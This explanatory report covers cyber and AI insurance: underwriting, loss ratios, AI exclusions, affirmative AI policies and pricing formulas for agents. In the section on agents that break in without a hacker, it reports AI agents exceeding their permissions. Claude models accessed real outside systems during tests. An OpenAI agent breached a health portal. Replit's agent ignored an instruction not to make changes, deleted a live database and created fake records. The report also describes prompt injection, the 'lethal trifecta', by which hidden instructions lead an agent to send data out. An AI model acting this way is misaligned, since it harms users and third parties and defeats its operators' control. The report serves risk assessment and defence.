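An insurer only has to believe that a defence is worth having before requiring it, but it has to estimate how much the defence reduces expected losses before offering a discount for it. Requirements are therefore easier to introduce when there are few claims to analyse, but they don't help an insurer distinguish between the firms that meet them.

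Insurers also began to scan their customers' systems from outside. A scanner looks up a firm's internet addresses and checks them for problems such as outdated software or a remote login page that anyone can reach. It can repeat the check every week, so the insurer can warn a customer about a new weakness months before renewal. But it can't detect whether the firm's backups work, or whether an old account still lets someone in with only a password.

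Insurers still have to ask about those. At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2025) requests a firm's web domains, which an insurer would need for a scan, but it also requests the firm's industry, revenue and number of employees, and includes questions about its security controls. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says that underwriting is more sophisticated than it was ten years ago but still relies on what customers say about themselves. Some of those statements turn out to be false, and a few have led to court cases. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is harsher, saying that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying customers' controls.

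### Do the controls predict claims?

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell insurance or security. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan, which sells cyber insurance and advice on reducing cyber risk, compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Firms that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Firms that used multifactor authentication, the control insurers had insisted on most, were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one.

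Marsh McLennan's explanation was that multifactor authentication works only if a firm uses it for every remote login and every important account. A firm that protects 95% of its accounts and a firm that protects all of them will both answer "yes" on the form, but an attacker can get into the first through a single unprotected account. A control also becomes less useful for setting prices once every insured firm has it, even if it prevents many attacks.

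Like the tidy stockrooms, secure settings may partly be a sign of careful managers, so requiring them of every customer might reduce claims by much less than the larger figure suggests.

The most important weaknesses can also change during a policy's term. At-Bay, which sells security services along with insurance, reports in *The Cyber Insurance Market Needs Rate* that between the second and third quarters of 2025, one ransomware group caused a 300% rise in incidents involving SonicWall, a brand of device that lets employees connect to the office remotely. An underwriter who priced a one-year policy that January could not have known to charge SonicWall users more, but a scan in August could have identified those users.

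Figures about victims alone don't show whether a defence works. Lion Specialty's *A third of D&O premium gone in four years*, an insurance newsletter, says that 60% of one ransomware group's victims had leading endpoint protection. To judge whether the software helped, an insurer also needs to know how many other firms had it. If 60% of all insured firms used it, firms with and without it were equally likely to become victims, but if 90% did, the firms without it were six times as likely to be hit. An insurer can work this out only if it records the defences of customers who never make a claim.

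Insurers don't always have good records of attacks, even on their own customers. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers often provide a lawyer to manage the investigation of an attack. The lawyer may not want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing, because people suing the customer could use a written record as evidence. This protects the customer in court but deprives the insurer of information it needs to set better prices.

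### Why some insurers had much lower losses

If some insurers were better at judging risk, they should have better results. NAIC lists 2024 loss ratios, which include the cost of defending claims, for the 20 largest US cyber insurers. These are the four lowest and four highest ratios.

| Insurer | Loss ratio, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Beazley | 9.24% |
| Hartford | 11.53% |
| AXIS | 26.73% |
| AXA | 36.03% |
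| Zurich | 78.31% |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 85.72% |
| QBE | 89.31% |
| Starr | 96.26% |

Starr paid out ten times as large a share of its premiums as Beazley did, but luck could account for much of the difference. If an insurer expects *n* independent claims, and the standard deviation of their sizes is *c* times the average, then its total claims will typically vary by a fraction √((1 + *c*²)/*n*) of their expected value. US insurers closed 9,941 cyber claims with a payment in 2024, so an insurer with 2.5% of the market might expect about 250.

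If *c* is 5, which is a guess, an insurer with an expected loss ratio of 49% would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Among 20 equally skilled insurers of this size, the best and worst loss ratios would typically be near 20% and 80%. If *c* is 10, chance alone could easily produce the whole range in the table. Cyber claims include a few enormous ones, so a single year's results are weak evidence of an insurer's skill. A better test would be whether the same insurers do well year after year.

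Insurers also differ in the kinds of customer they cover. In a report described by Claims Journal (2026), Chubb found that average claim size had stayed stable for small firms but risen dramatically for large ones. Some insurers also sell more excess policies, which pay only after another insurer's limit runs out. In 2024 insurers closed 21 excess claims without payment for every one they paid, so an insurer with many such policies will usually do very well but occasionally have a year of very large losses.

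A low loss ratio can also result from high prices. If two insurers each expect $45 of claims from identical customers, and one charges $100 while the other charges $150, their loss ratios will be 45% and 30%, even though neither is better at selecting customers or preventing attacks. Higher prices could likewise explain the whole market's recovery after 2021. If claims per policy had stayed at their 2020 level, the rise in the average premium alone would have cut the loss ratio from about 67% to 25% by 2022. The ratio didn't fall nearly that far, so the recovery is not good evidence that the new requirements reduced claims.

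A loss ratio may not reflect an insurer's skill at preventing attacks. If the insurer passes the savings on to its customers, its loss ratio will look ordinary. At-Bay's was 55.78% in 2024, slightly worse than the market's, but we can't judge from that whether its scans and security services work. That would require comparing how often its customers have claims with how often similar firms insured elsewhere do, ideally after assigning the services at random.

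### The market in 2026

Cyber insurance has become cheaper since 2024, even though losses are rising. The US loss ratio rose for the second year in a row in 2025, to 53%, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). It had not been above 50% since the ransomware surge. Yet US prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. In *2026 Cyber + Technology State of the Market at a Glance* (2026), CRC Group, a broker that sells this insurance, expected prices to stay fairly low for the rest of the year unless one event hit many firms at once.

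Total US cyber premiums were $7.5 billion in 2025, up from $7.1 billion, but most of the increase came from insurers moving existing business into the country, according to Reinsurance News. It also cites AM Best as saying that many large companies with good security have partly or entirely left the market and now insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. That looks like adverse selection, though these companies can also afford to bear their own losses.

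When prices fall, insurers also compete for customers by requiring less of them, and Trout and colleagues warn that this leads to larger losses and a more abrupt price rise later. There is little sign yet that insurers have stopped requiring the main security controls. Analysts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive said that firms with weak security could expect more scrutiny and narrower cover, while well-prepared firms could get better terms. Some of these analysts work for companies that sell risk models to insurers.

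### Would insurers price AI just as crudely?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this history. They argue that insurers will lack useful data, because developers and deployers have strong incentives to hide their failures and past incidents may not resemble future ones. They also expect insurers to struggle to judge a firm's safeguards. Nobody is sure which safeguards work best, most insurers don't employ the experts needed for a proper technical assessment, and customers will prefer an insurer that asks fewer questions.

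Insurers will therefore set premiums by a firm's size and industry, which may keep them solvent. But insurance will then give firms little reason to spend more on safety, because doing so won't lower their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require incident reports, tests and audits early, instead of waiting for insurers. The United States waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the law had still not taken effect in October 2025.

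Insurers should still be able to build good models of crashes by self-driving cars, because crashes are frequent and hard to hide. For years, a few insurers have also guaranteed the performance of narrow AI systems.

Much of the argument fits the evidence. Competition discouraged insurers from asking questions, and they learned little from their own claims. Woods and Moore reached a similar view in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, before the worst of the ransomware losses. They call cyber insurance "a weak form of governance" and its discounts only a marginal incentive to invest in security, in a conclusion quoted in Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance*.

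But the claim about prices is too strong. Most of the rate schedules that Romanosky and colleagues found did adjust for security, though badly, because the adjustments depended on applicants' answers, which were easy to give and hard to check. This is more hopeful for AI because better tests could fix that problem, whereas insurers with no interest in safety would not use them.

Other legal scholars are more optimistic about the market itself. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, which they call a thriving $16.6 billion business in the United States. (NAIC's figure for the US in 2024 is $9.14 billion, and $16.6 billion is closer to the worldwide total.) Their prediction is compatible with the view of Schwarcz and Wolff, who agree that cyber insurance grew, because a line of insurance can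 make money for decades without making its customers any safer.

### Trout's reply

Trout agrees that insurers will find it hard to price each AI company's risk, but thinks the lessons of cyber insurance are less bleak.

The first part of the reply is that insurers can require specific safeguards, so they don't need accurate discounts. The spread of multifactor authentication supports this. FDD reports that security chiefs say underwriting gives them leverage with their boards, but that underwriting has not changed firms' security as much as policymakers expected. Insurers were also slow, agreeing on these requirements more than twenty years after the first policies and only after heavy losses, even though the controls had existed long before.

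Trout also argues that insurers have started to solve their information problem by scanning customers continuously and by working with cloud companies, which can see how a customer has set up its systems. Scans improve on an annual form, especially when a new weakness appears between renewals, but insurers still use questionnaires as well. This approach may suit AI better than cyber, because an insurer can test a live AI system directly and fairly cheaply. One good test could also inform the price of many policies, since hundreds of shops may use the same chatbot, whereas every large company's network is different.

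The last part of the reply accepts that prices may stay crude. Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something from how much of it they do. Charging for car insurance by the mile gives drivers a reason to drive less, though not to drive more carefully. Trout argues that premiums based on an AI company's scale and industry would work the same way. They would make the company pay early for some of the harm it might cause later, and slow a race to release products too quickly.

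This works only if the premium rises with the risky activity and is large enough to matter. Cyber premiums often meet neither condition. In the schedule above, a firm whose assets grew from $100 million to $200 million would pay $2,000 more, which would hardly change its plans. If it gave AI agents access to all its systems without growing, it would pay nothing extra. Even the link between size and risk is uncertain. *Refocusing the Lens* (2024), by Marsh McLennan's reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, compared commercial models of cyber losses and found that a firm's revenue was the main reason their estimates differed. Trout has in mind much larger premiums, paid by a few leading developers required to insure against catastrophes, and these could have a stronger effect.

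Charging by activity can also discourage careful firms. In a hypothetical example, a careful company's AI agent causes $1 of expected losses per thousand tasks and a careless company's causes $3. If the agents do equal amounts of work and the insurer can't tell the companies apart, it charges both $2 before expenses. The premiums cover the total expected losses, but the careful company pays twice its agent's expected losses and may use the agent too little, while the careless company pays a third less than its agent's expected losses.

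## What has AI cost insurers so far, and what will they cover?

Nobody knows how much AI has cost insurers, because most of them don't record whether AI played a part in a claim. News reports and lawsuits give a rough idea of what goes wrong, but they don't show what insurers have paid. Even without this data, insurers have started to decide which AI losses to cover, and they disagree widely.

### Incidents, lawsuits and paid claims

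An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, or nearly did. Not every incident leads to a lawsuit, and an incident results in a paid claim only if a policy requires an insurer to pay.

Many events appear in only one or two of these counts. Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada was an incident and a legal claim, but the C$812 award would fall below most companies' deductibles. If a chatbot gives a client bad advice, an insurer may pay for a private settlement that no journalist hears about. A company that sends money to criminals after a fake video call may claim on its crime insurance without suing anyone.

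### What the public record contains

In September 2026, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. It studies 713 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, together with 249 generative AI lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation. Hinton (2026) describes the findings in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

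Misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) made up 599 of the incidents, or 84%. Of the lawsuits, 150 (60%) accused developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly. The two lists differ so much partly because the victim of a deepfake scam often can't find the scammer to sue, while a publisher whose books were used to train a model knows which company used them and that the company has money.

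Neither list contains much about ordinary businesses that use AI; in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, Sellers (2026) notes that these deployers "barely register in the data yet". An underwriter would also learn little about the hardware chain from the 599 deepfakes and 150 copyright suits.

The AI Incident Database (2026) does include some cases closer to what a business might insure. The 148 entries it added between May and July 2026 include one in which an AI agent inside Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't supposed to see it. But scams and consumer fraud using synthetic media were the largest category in the database's previous review, covering February to April.

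Romanosky and Robinson caution that many of the incidents have not been fully confirmed. The record also depends on what journalists choose to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to US investors. It linked more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. These companies may cause more harm because more people use their products, but they also get more press. According to the study, incident databases miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking firms. The study had no data on what the incidents cost.

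Counts of AI lawsuits depend heavily on which cases they include. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% from 2024 and more than three times RAND's total for all years. According to Insurance Journal, a study by the broker Gallagher found almost the same growth, 137%, and nearly eleven times as many AI lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. Patent and copyright claims together made up only 23% of cases in Gallagher's data, compared with 60% in RAND's. Gallagher's data came from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, according to Carrier Management. All these sources report that lawsuits are increasing quickly, but an underwriter couldn't use any of the counts as a claim frequency without knowing how many companies were using AI and might have been sued.

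### Is AI causing fewer incidents for each use?

Trout and colleagues report that AIUC built two indexes to compare AI incidents with AI use. The incident index uses sources such as public databases and litigation records, and the usage index uses sources such as daily messages and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350%.

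Over two years, incidents therefore rose to 2 × 2 = 4 times their original level, while usage rose to 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 times. The number of incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%:

4 / 20.25 ≈ 0.20

This would help an insurer that charged by usage, but one that charged each company a fixed premium would still face four times as many incidents if its customers followed the same pattern.

The fall also doesn't reflect how much each incident costs. If the average incident had become five times as expensive, the expected loss per use would be about the same. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are getting more serious. They contrast the refund policy invented by Air Canada's chatbot with recent wrongful death suits and a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that alleges false statements by Google's AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

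Trout and colleagues say the result survived their sensitivity tests, but the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. They also call the indices fragile because each combines very different things. For example, a deepfake and a deleted database both count as incidents, though they have different causes and affect different policies. Dropping some data sources would not correct a bias they share. If journalists stopped reporting minor chatbot mistakes as these became common, incidents per use would appear to fall even if the systems were no safer.

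### What insurers have paid

The best recent evidence on claims comes from Allianz Commercial, a large insurer of businesses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that companies in Allianz's annual survey rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but that AI isn't among the 20 largest causes of loss in insurance claims data. Confirmed AI losses remain relatively low.

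Allianz argues the true figure is higher because insurers file many AI losses under other headings, such as cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers lawsuits against a company's leaders. A company may not know AI was involved in a loss, for instance if an employee used a public chatbot without permission. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Allianz also thinks claims may rise sharply as more companies adopt AI.

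Insurers plausibly undercount AI losses, since they rarely look for them. But if nobody has counted the hidden losses, nobody can say how large they are compared with the confirmed ones.

AI can also raise insurers' costs when no customer's AI has failed. Criminals use it to write convincing phishing emails and find weaknesses in software, and the victims make ordinary cyber claims. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) describes businesses reporting more cyber incidents as AI speeds up attacks. An insurer could have large losses this way even if its policies excluded every AI product its customers used.

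The new AI policies have provided little information so far. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no seller that had published how its losses developed over time. Armilla and AIUC, two of the best-known sellers, had been writing such cover for less than two years. Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 but doesn't publish separate loss figures for it. With so few claims, any insurer's own AI experience has close to zero credibility.

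### Silent cover

The hardware chain's standard liability policy doesn't mention AI, so it would probably cover a claim by the customer injured by the chatbot's advice about bleach, even though the underwriter never asked about a chatbot. This is called silent cover, meaning cover for a risk that the policy neither expressly includes nor excludes.

Silent cover can leave an insurer with too little premium. Suppose an insurer covers 500 shops, and chatbots add $2,000 a year to each shop's expected claims (these figures are invented). If the underwriter set the premiums before the shops had chatbots, the insurer would be short by $1 million a year and might not notice until the claims arrived. Customers can't be sure they are covered, because the insurer may argue that an old term excludes the loss.

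Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. The estimate can only be rough, because they also say many insurers don't know how exposed they are. Most of the exposure is in cyber, general liability, D&O, and technology errors and omissions policies.

Romanosky and Robinson also read insurers' filings with US state regulators. They found that some insurers exclude AI losses and others expressly cover them, and inferred that the largest group does neither. As Hinton summarises their view, a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI losses, but the omission makes a dispute more likely.

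Insurers had the same problem with cyber risk. After NotPetya, companies claimed under property policies written without malware in mind. Lloyd's then told its insurers to state whether their policies covered cyber losses. Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar statements about AI. Insurers have begun to end silent AI cover on their own, mostly by adding exclusions.

### Verisk's three exclusions

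Verisk, the parent company of ISO, introduced three optional AI exclusions that insurers could use from January 2026. Each is an endorsement, which is an amendment to a standard policy. Insurance Journal gives Verisk's description of them.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
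| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright infringement in advertisements. If the hardware chain's chatbot falsely told customers that a rival sold stolen tools, either of the first two forms would exclude the rival's claim. Only CG 40 47 would exclude the bleach injury. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover harm from a firm's products or finished work, so it might affect a company that makes a talking toy.

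The forms define generative AI broadly, as a machine-based learning system or model trained on data that can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. That includes chatbots and most of today's AI agents. It might also include a camera system that only labels a part as sound or defective, if a label counts as a "response".

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and insurers and policyholders may disagree about how close the connection must be. Suppose an employee of an insured business asks a chatbot to draft instructions for using a ladder, checks them and prints them. A customer follows the instructions and falls. The insurer could say the injury arose out of generative AI, while the business could say it arose from the employee's failure to spot a mistake. No major court decision has settled how to read the new exclusions.

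The exclusions don't affect most of the lawsuits in the RAND study, because a shop that uses a model isn't responsible for how the developer trained it. They also change little for customers who lose only money, as Moffatt did, because general liability insurance usually didn't cover such losses before. The exclusions would matter most if chatbots and agents started to cause many physical injuries.

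### Broader exclusions

The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with a form called PC 51380. P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, an industry newsletter, describes it as excluding any claim that arises from the use, deployment or development of AI by any person or entity. The form applies to D&O insurance, errors and omissions insurance, and fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage money for others, such as pension plan trustees.

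According to Insurance Journal, this includes content that a company made with AI, its failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, its policies about AI, and any breach of its legal duties in using AI. Hinton points out that the exclusion would also apply if shareholders sued a company's directors for exaggerating what its AI could do, even though no AI system had failed. On a literal reading, the form might even exclude a claim over a bad contract that a supplier had drafted with a chatbot.

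Some insurers of architects and engineers exclude mistakes in AI-generated drawings, specifications and code. Others, including AIG, Great American and Philadelphia Indemnity, have filed their own exclusions, but the full wording is not always public.

### How often do insurers use the exclusions?

A filing shows that an insurer has asked a regulator to accept a form, or notified the regulator that it might use one. The insurer may then attach the form to every policy, to a few risky ones or to none.

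Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more insurers were filing to use the three Verisk exclusions and that she expected rapid adoption. The exclusions could spread quickly because ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies. But Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had adopted them, and Romanosky and Robinson had no data on how widely insurers were using them.

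If an insurer excludes AI, customers who use AI may switch to a rival that covers it. McMullin expects some insurers to charge a higher premium for the risk instead of excluding it. CSIS calls the industry's response a "retreat", which fits the filings, but the evidence doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

### What AI policies pay for

Some insurers sell affirmative cover, either in a separate AI policy or by adding AI to an existing one. The policies differ most in what has to happen before the insurer pays. This table is based mainly on the public descriptions collected by Leung and colleagues.

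| Seller | What triggers payment | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system performs worse than its seller guaranteed | Limit for each guarantee; price depends on volume |
| HSB | Someone brings a liability claim against a small business over AI | Launched in March 2026 |
| Armilla | A model error or agent failure leads to a liability claim | Limit of up to $25 million |
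| AIUC | An agent makes a false statement, infringes intellectual property or leaks data, causing a loss | Limit of up to $50 million; linked to an audit |
| Testudo | Someone brings a liability claim over AI | For mid-sized companies; sold since January 2026 |
| CFC | A claim falls under a technology, professional or cyber policy whose wording includes AI | Added to existing policies |

A performance guarantee works differently from liability insurance. In an invented example, a software company promises a client that its chatbot will get no more than 2% of answers wrong, and agrees to pay $4 for each mistake above that rate. The chatbot answers 500,000 questions and gets 3% wrong. That is 15,000 mistakes, 5,000 more than the guarantee allows, so the company owes the client $20,000, and the insurer reimburses the company. The client doesn't have to sue or prove that the company was careless.

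But if one of the wrong answers is about bleach and ammonia, it counts as a $4 loss under the guarantee, like any other mistake. The injured customer may sue for $1 million. That claim falls under liability insurance, which might have to pay even if the chatbot met its 2% target. A company that wants protection against both kinds of loss may need two policies.

HSB is the boiler insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, which now belongs to Munich Re. Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are new companies that design and sell policies but rely on established insurers to bear the losses. For example, Chaucer and Axis Capital back Armilla's liability policy. Armilla also sells a warranty that software companies can offer their customers.

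CFC is clarifying its existing cover. It and some other insurers are adding AI to their technology, professional and cyber policies, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. CFC is also among the insurers that pay to defend intellectual property claims involving AI. Coalition, a cyber insurer, added wording in March 2024 for security failures related to AI and for fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. AXA XL's 2024 endorsement covers companies that build their own AI applications for risks including poisoned training data and violations of the EU's AI Act.

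PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives limits of $2 million to $50 million for separate AI policies, with premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Those limits may be enough for a chain of hardware shops, but the largest AI developers would need much more cover than this market sells. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books, and a $50 million policy that paid out in full would have covered about 3% of that.

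Insurers publish few of the conditions that customers must meet. AIUC links its cover to an audit against its own standard. Munich Re requires regular reports on how the insured system performs, which could help it notice a problem before many customers make claims. According to Leung and colleagues, Armilla and HSB refer to public lists of AI security threats when they assess customers. Insurers that cover discrimination claims by employees increasingly want documents showing how a company controls bias in its AI.

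The exclusions in these policies are harder to find, since sellers advertise coverage more than exclusions. The policies probably have the usual exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing. Romanosky and Robinson also found that no insurer had filed a separate AI policy in the "admitted" market, where state regulators oversee policy forms. Several AI policies are instead "surplus lines" products, which insurers can write more freely. This makes it easier to cover new risks, but buyers may have less protection if the insurer fails.

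### When an AI agent breaks in without a hacker

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their systems acted in ways nobody intended. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists them, starting with an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

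Cyber policies typically pay when someone gains unauthorised access to a computer system. The people who wrote them had human attackers in mind, so an AI agent that acts without a human attacker can cause several kinds of dispute over coverage.

The victim of such a break-in has the simplest claim. It didn't authorise the access, so its own cyber policy should probably pay. But if the policy requires a malicious act, the insurer might question whether there was one, since neither the agent's developer nor the people testing it meant to harm the victim.

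The company running the agent is in a harder position if the victim sues. Its insurer could argue that the harm was no accident because the company ordered an attack, though on a different target. The company could reply that it intended to attack only a simulation.

An agent can also damage its user's systems without any unauthorised access. Trout and colleagues describe a case in which a user told Replit's coding agent not to make any changes, but it deleted a live database and created about 4,000 fake records. The agent had permission to use the database, so a policy that pays only for intrusions wouldn't cover the damage. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures, but the insurer and the customer might disagree about whether deleting the wrong thing counts as a system failure.

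Prompt injection is even harder to classify. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI agent reads and follows them. The attacker is human, but the agent uses access its owner gave it. Leung and colleagues leave open whether this is unauthorised access under an ordinary cyber policy.

Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability*, asks who is accountable when an AI system, rather than a person, breaks into a network. The question is partly one of criminal law, but insurers may have to pay long before prosecutors answer it, because a company can owe damages for carelessness even if nobody committed a crime.

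Cyber insurers were narrowing their AI wording earlier in 2026, before Anthropic disclosed its cases. There is little public evidence that they have since agreed on how to treat an agent that acts alone. On 23 September the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published a report on AI losses, which Hinton (2026) discusses in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*. The report gives four scenarios: a payment fraud using a deepfake, an AI-related data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an important AI provider. A break-in by an agent might fit the second or third. According to the report, the scenarios involve different policies, but it doesn't specify which policy would pay for each one.

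A better definition would have to include access by software as well as by people, and specify whose permission counts. It would also have to specify whether insurers should treat an agent's action as a deliberate act of the company using it. If so, the standard exclusion for intentional harm could remove much of the cover that companies using agents want most.

### Which AI risks are covered, disputed or excluded?

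Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions: 14 products that expressly cover AI, six older kinds of insurance such as cyber and directors' and officers' liability, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently classified each of the 1,430 combinations, using public material available up to May 2026, and settled most disagreements by discussion.

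| Insurer's public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or disputed | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| None, or too little evidence | 969 | – |

The first row doesn't mean insurers cover half of all AI risks. More than half of the 26 items were AI insurance products, so the share would have been lower if the researchers had included more exclusions. The method also gives a product from a small new company the same weight as a kind of policy that millions of firms hold. And some threats overlap, such as two types of prompt injection.

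The researchers also counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it or used a broad term that seemed to include it. The actual policy might have conditions or exclusions that the description leaves out, so they regard their figure for express cover as an upper limit.

By the researchers' count, AIUC's policy covers 44 of the 55 threats, Coalition's AI wording 41, Armilla's liability policy 30, Testudo's 22 and Munich Re's guarantee 12. These differences may partly arise because AIUC describes its coverage broadly while Munich Re makes a precise promise about performance. Berkley's form excludes 39 threats and Verisk's only three, but the researchers counted only the threats that Verisk's published wording directly captures. A court that read "arising out of" broadly could find that Verisk's form excludes many more.

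The general pattern is more informative than the totals.

| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Covered by several AI policies | False statements by a model, copyright infringement, leaks of confidential data, a model that becomes less accurate over time |
| Mostly dependent on older wording | Employees' unapproved use of AI, attacks that run up a company's computing bill |
| Excluded by particular insurers | AI-generated building plans, claims against directors over the company's use of AI |
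| Hard to insure at all | Exaggerating what a product's AI can do, one foundation model failing for many customers at once |

The same event can belong in more than one row. If a lawyer files a document citing court cases that a chatbot invented, an AI policy might expressly cover the mistake, the lawyer's ordinary professional policy might be silent on it, and a policy with Berkley's form would exclude it. Losses from deepfake fraud can also be split between policies. In 2024 criminals imitated an executive at the engineering company Arup on a video call and stole about $25 million. After a fraud like that, a deepfake policy might pay for the investigation, while recovering the stolen money would depend on the wording of the company's crime insurance.

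An AI agent is especially vulnerable to prompt injection if it can see private data, read material from untrusted sources and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page that makes the agent send the private data away. None of the 26 products expressly covers or excludes this combination, although it is one of the most important causes of prompt injection losses. Leung and colleagues argue that insurers should ask about it before offering cover, because a company can prevent the attack by removing any one of the three abilities. Filters that catch about 95% of known attacks are less reliable, since an attacker can keep trying.

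In a follow-up study, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, Leung and colleagues compared their 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy, which didn't appear in any of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Insurers may have chosen risks they can measure over ones that occur often. But a model that slowly gets worse at spotting defective parts could cost a manufacturer a lot of money without making the news, so companies may still need the cover even though no incidents were reported.

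## What would an underwriter need to know about an AI system?

The price of affirmative cover, like that of any other policy, starts from the expected loss, so the underwriter needs to know how much a customer uses its AI system, how often the system fails and how much the failures cost. The underwriter also needs to know which safeguards the customer has, and how soon a change to the system will make this information out of date.

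### Questions for each part of the price

Trout and colleagues list about twenty questions an underwriter might ask. The table groups most of them by the part of the price the answers affect.

| Part of the price | What the underwriter would ask |
|---|---|
| Exposure | How many conversations or tasks does the system handle? How many end in an action, such as a refund? |
| Frequency | How often does the system fail at its usual tasks? How varied are those tasks? How often do employees overrule it? |
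| Severity | What can the system read, change or spend? Does it carry out actions or only recommend them? Do customers see its output? |
| Adjustments | What filters and fallbacks does the firm have? Who manages AI risk, and can that person switch the system off? |
| How long the estimate holds | Who can change the model, its instructions or its tools? Does the firm record each version, and can it go back to an old one? |

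Some questions about severity are easy to answer. If the hardware chain's chatbot can issue refunds of up to $200 each and $5,000 a day in total, an attacker who takes control of it can steal at most $5,000 a day in refunds. The insurer can check those caps without predicting what the chatbot will do. But no setting caps the losses if the chatbot tells someone to mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas.

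Trout and colleagues think that some of the most useful information concerns the staff. They suggest asking whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of the three abilities in the lethal trifecta. The rule treats making important changes the same way as sending information out. Their suggestion is plausible, but they offer no claims data to support it. A well-informed manager may also be more a sign of a careful firm than a cause of fewer losses.

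### A pricing formula for AI agents

Trout and colleagues combine this information in a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)

Underwriters could estimate severity from past AI incidents, although public databases rarely give dollar amounts. They could also estimate it from similar mistakes by people. For example, a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. Red teaming can help show how bad the worst incidents might be.

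Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations to estimate the probability of an incident until insurers have enough claims data. They would prefer to base exposure on a direct measure of AI use rather than on a firm's revenue or size. One such measure is the number of requests the firm sends to its foundation model.

System specifications are features that affect risk in ways that are hard to measure exactly. An underwriter might give a larger discount for CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that keeps an agent's instructions separate from the data it reads, than for a filter that tries to recognise attacks. Trout and colleagues cite precedents in nuclear insurance, where premiums differ by up to about 40%, and in cyber insurance, where discounts reach 25%. The sector factor raises the price where mistakes cost more, as in financial services. The accumulation loading is an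 added charge for the chance that one cause will produce many claims, and Trout and colleagues consider it the most uncertain term.

An insurer would have to change the formula before using it. The formula leaves out expenses such as the broker's commission, and testing could add a large new one. It also counts every incident as a claim. A performance evaluation measures how often a system fails, but most failures may never lead to a claim, so the formula needs another factor for the share that do.

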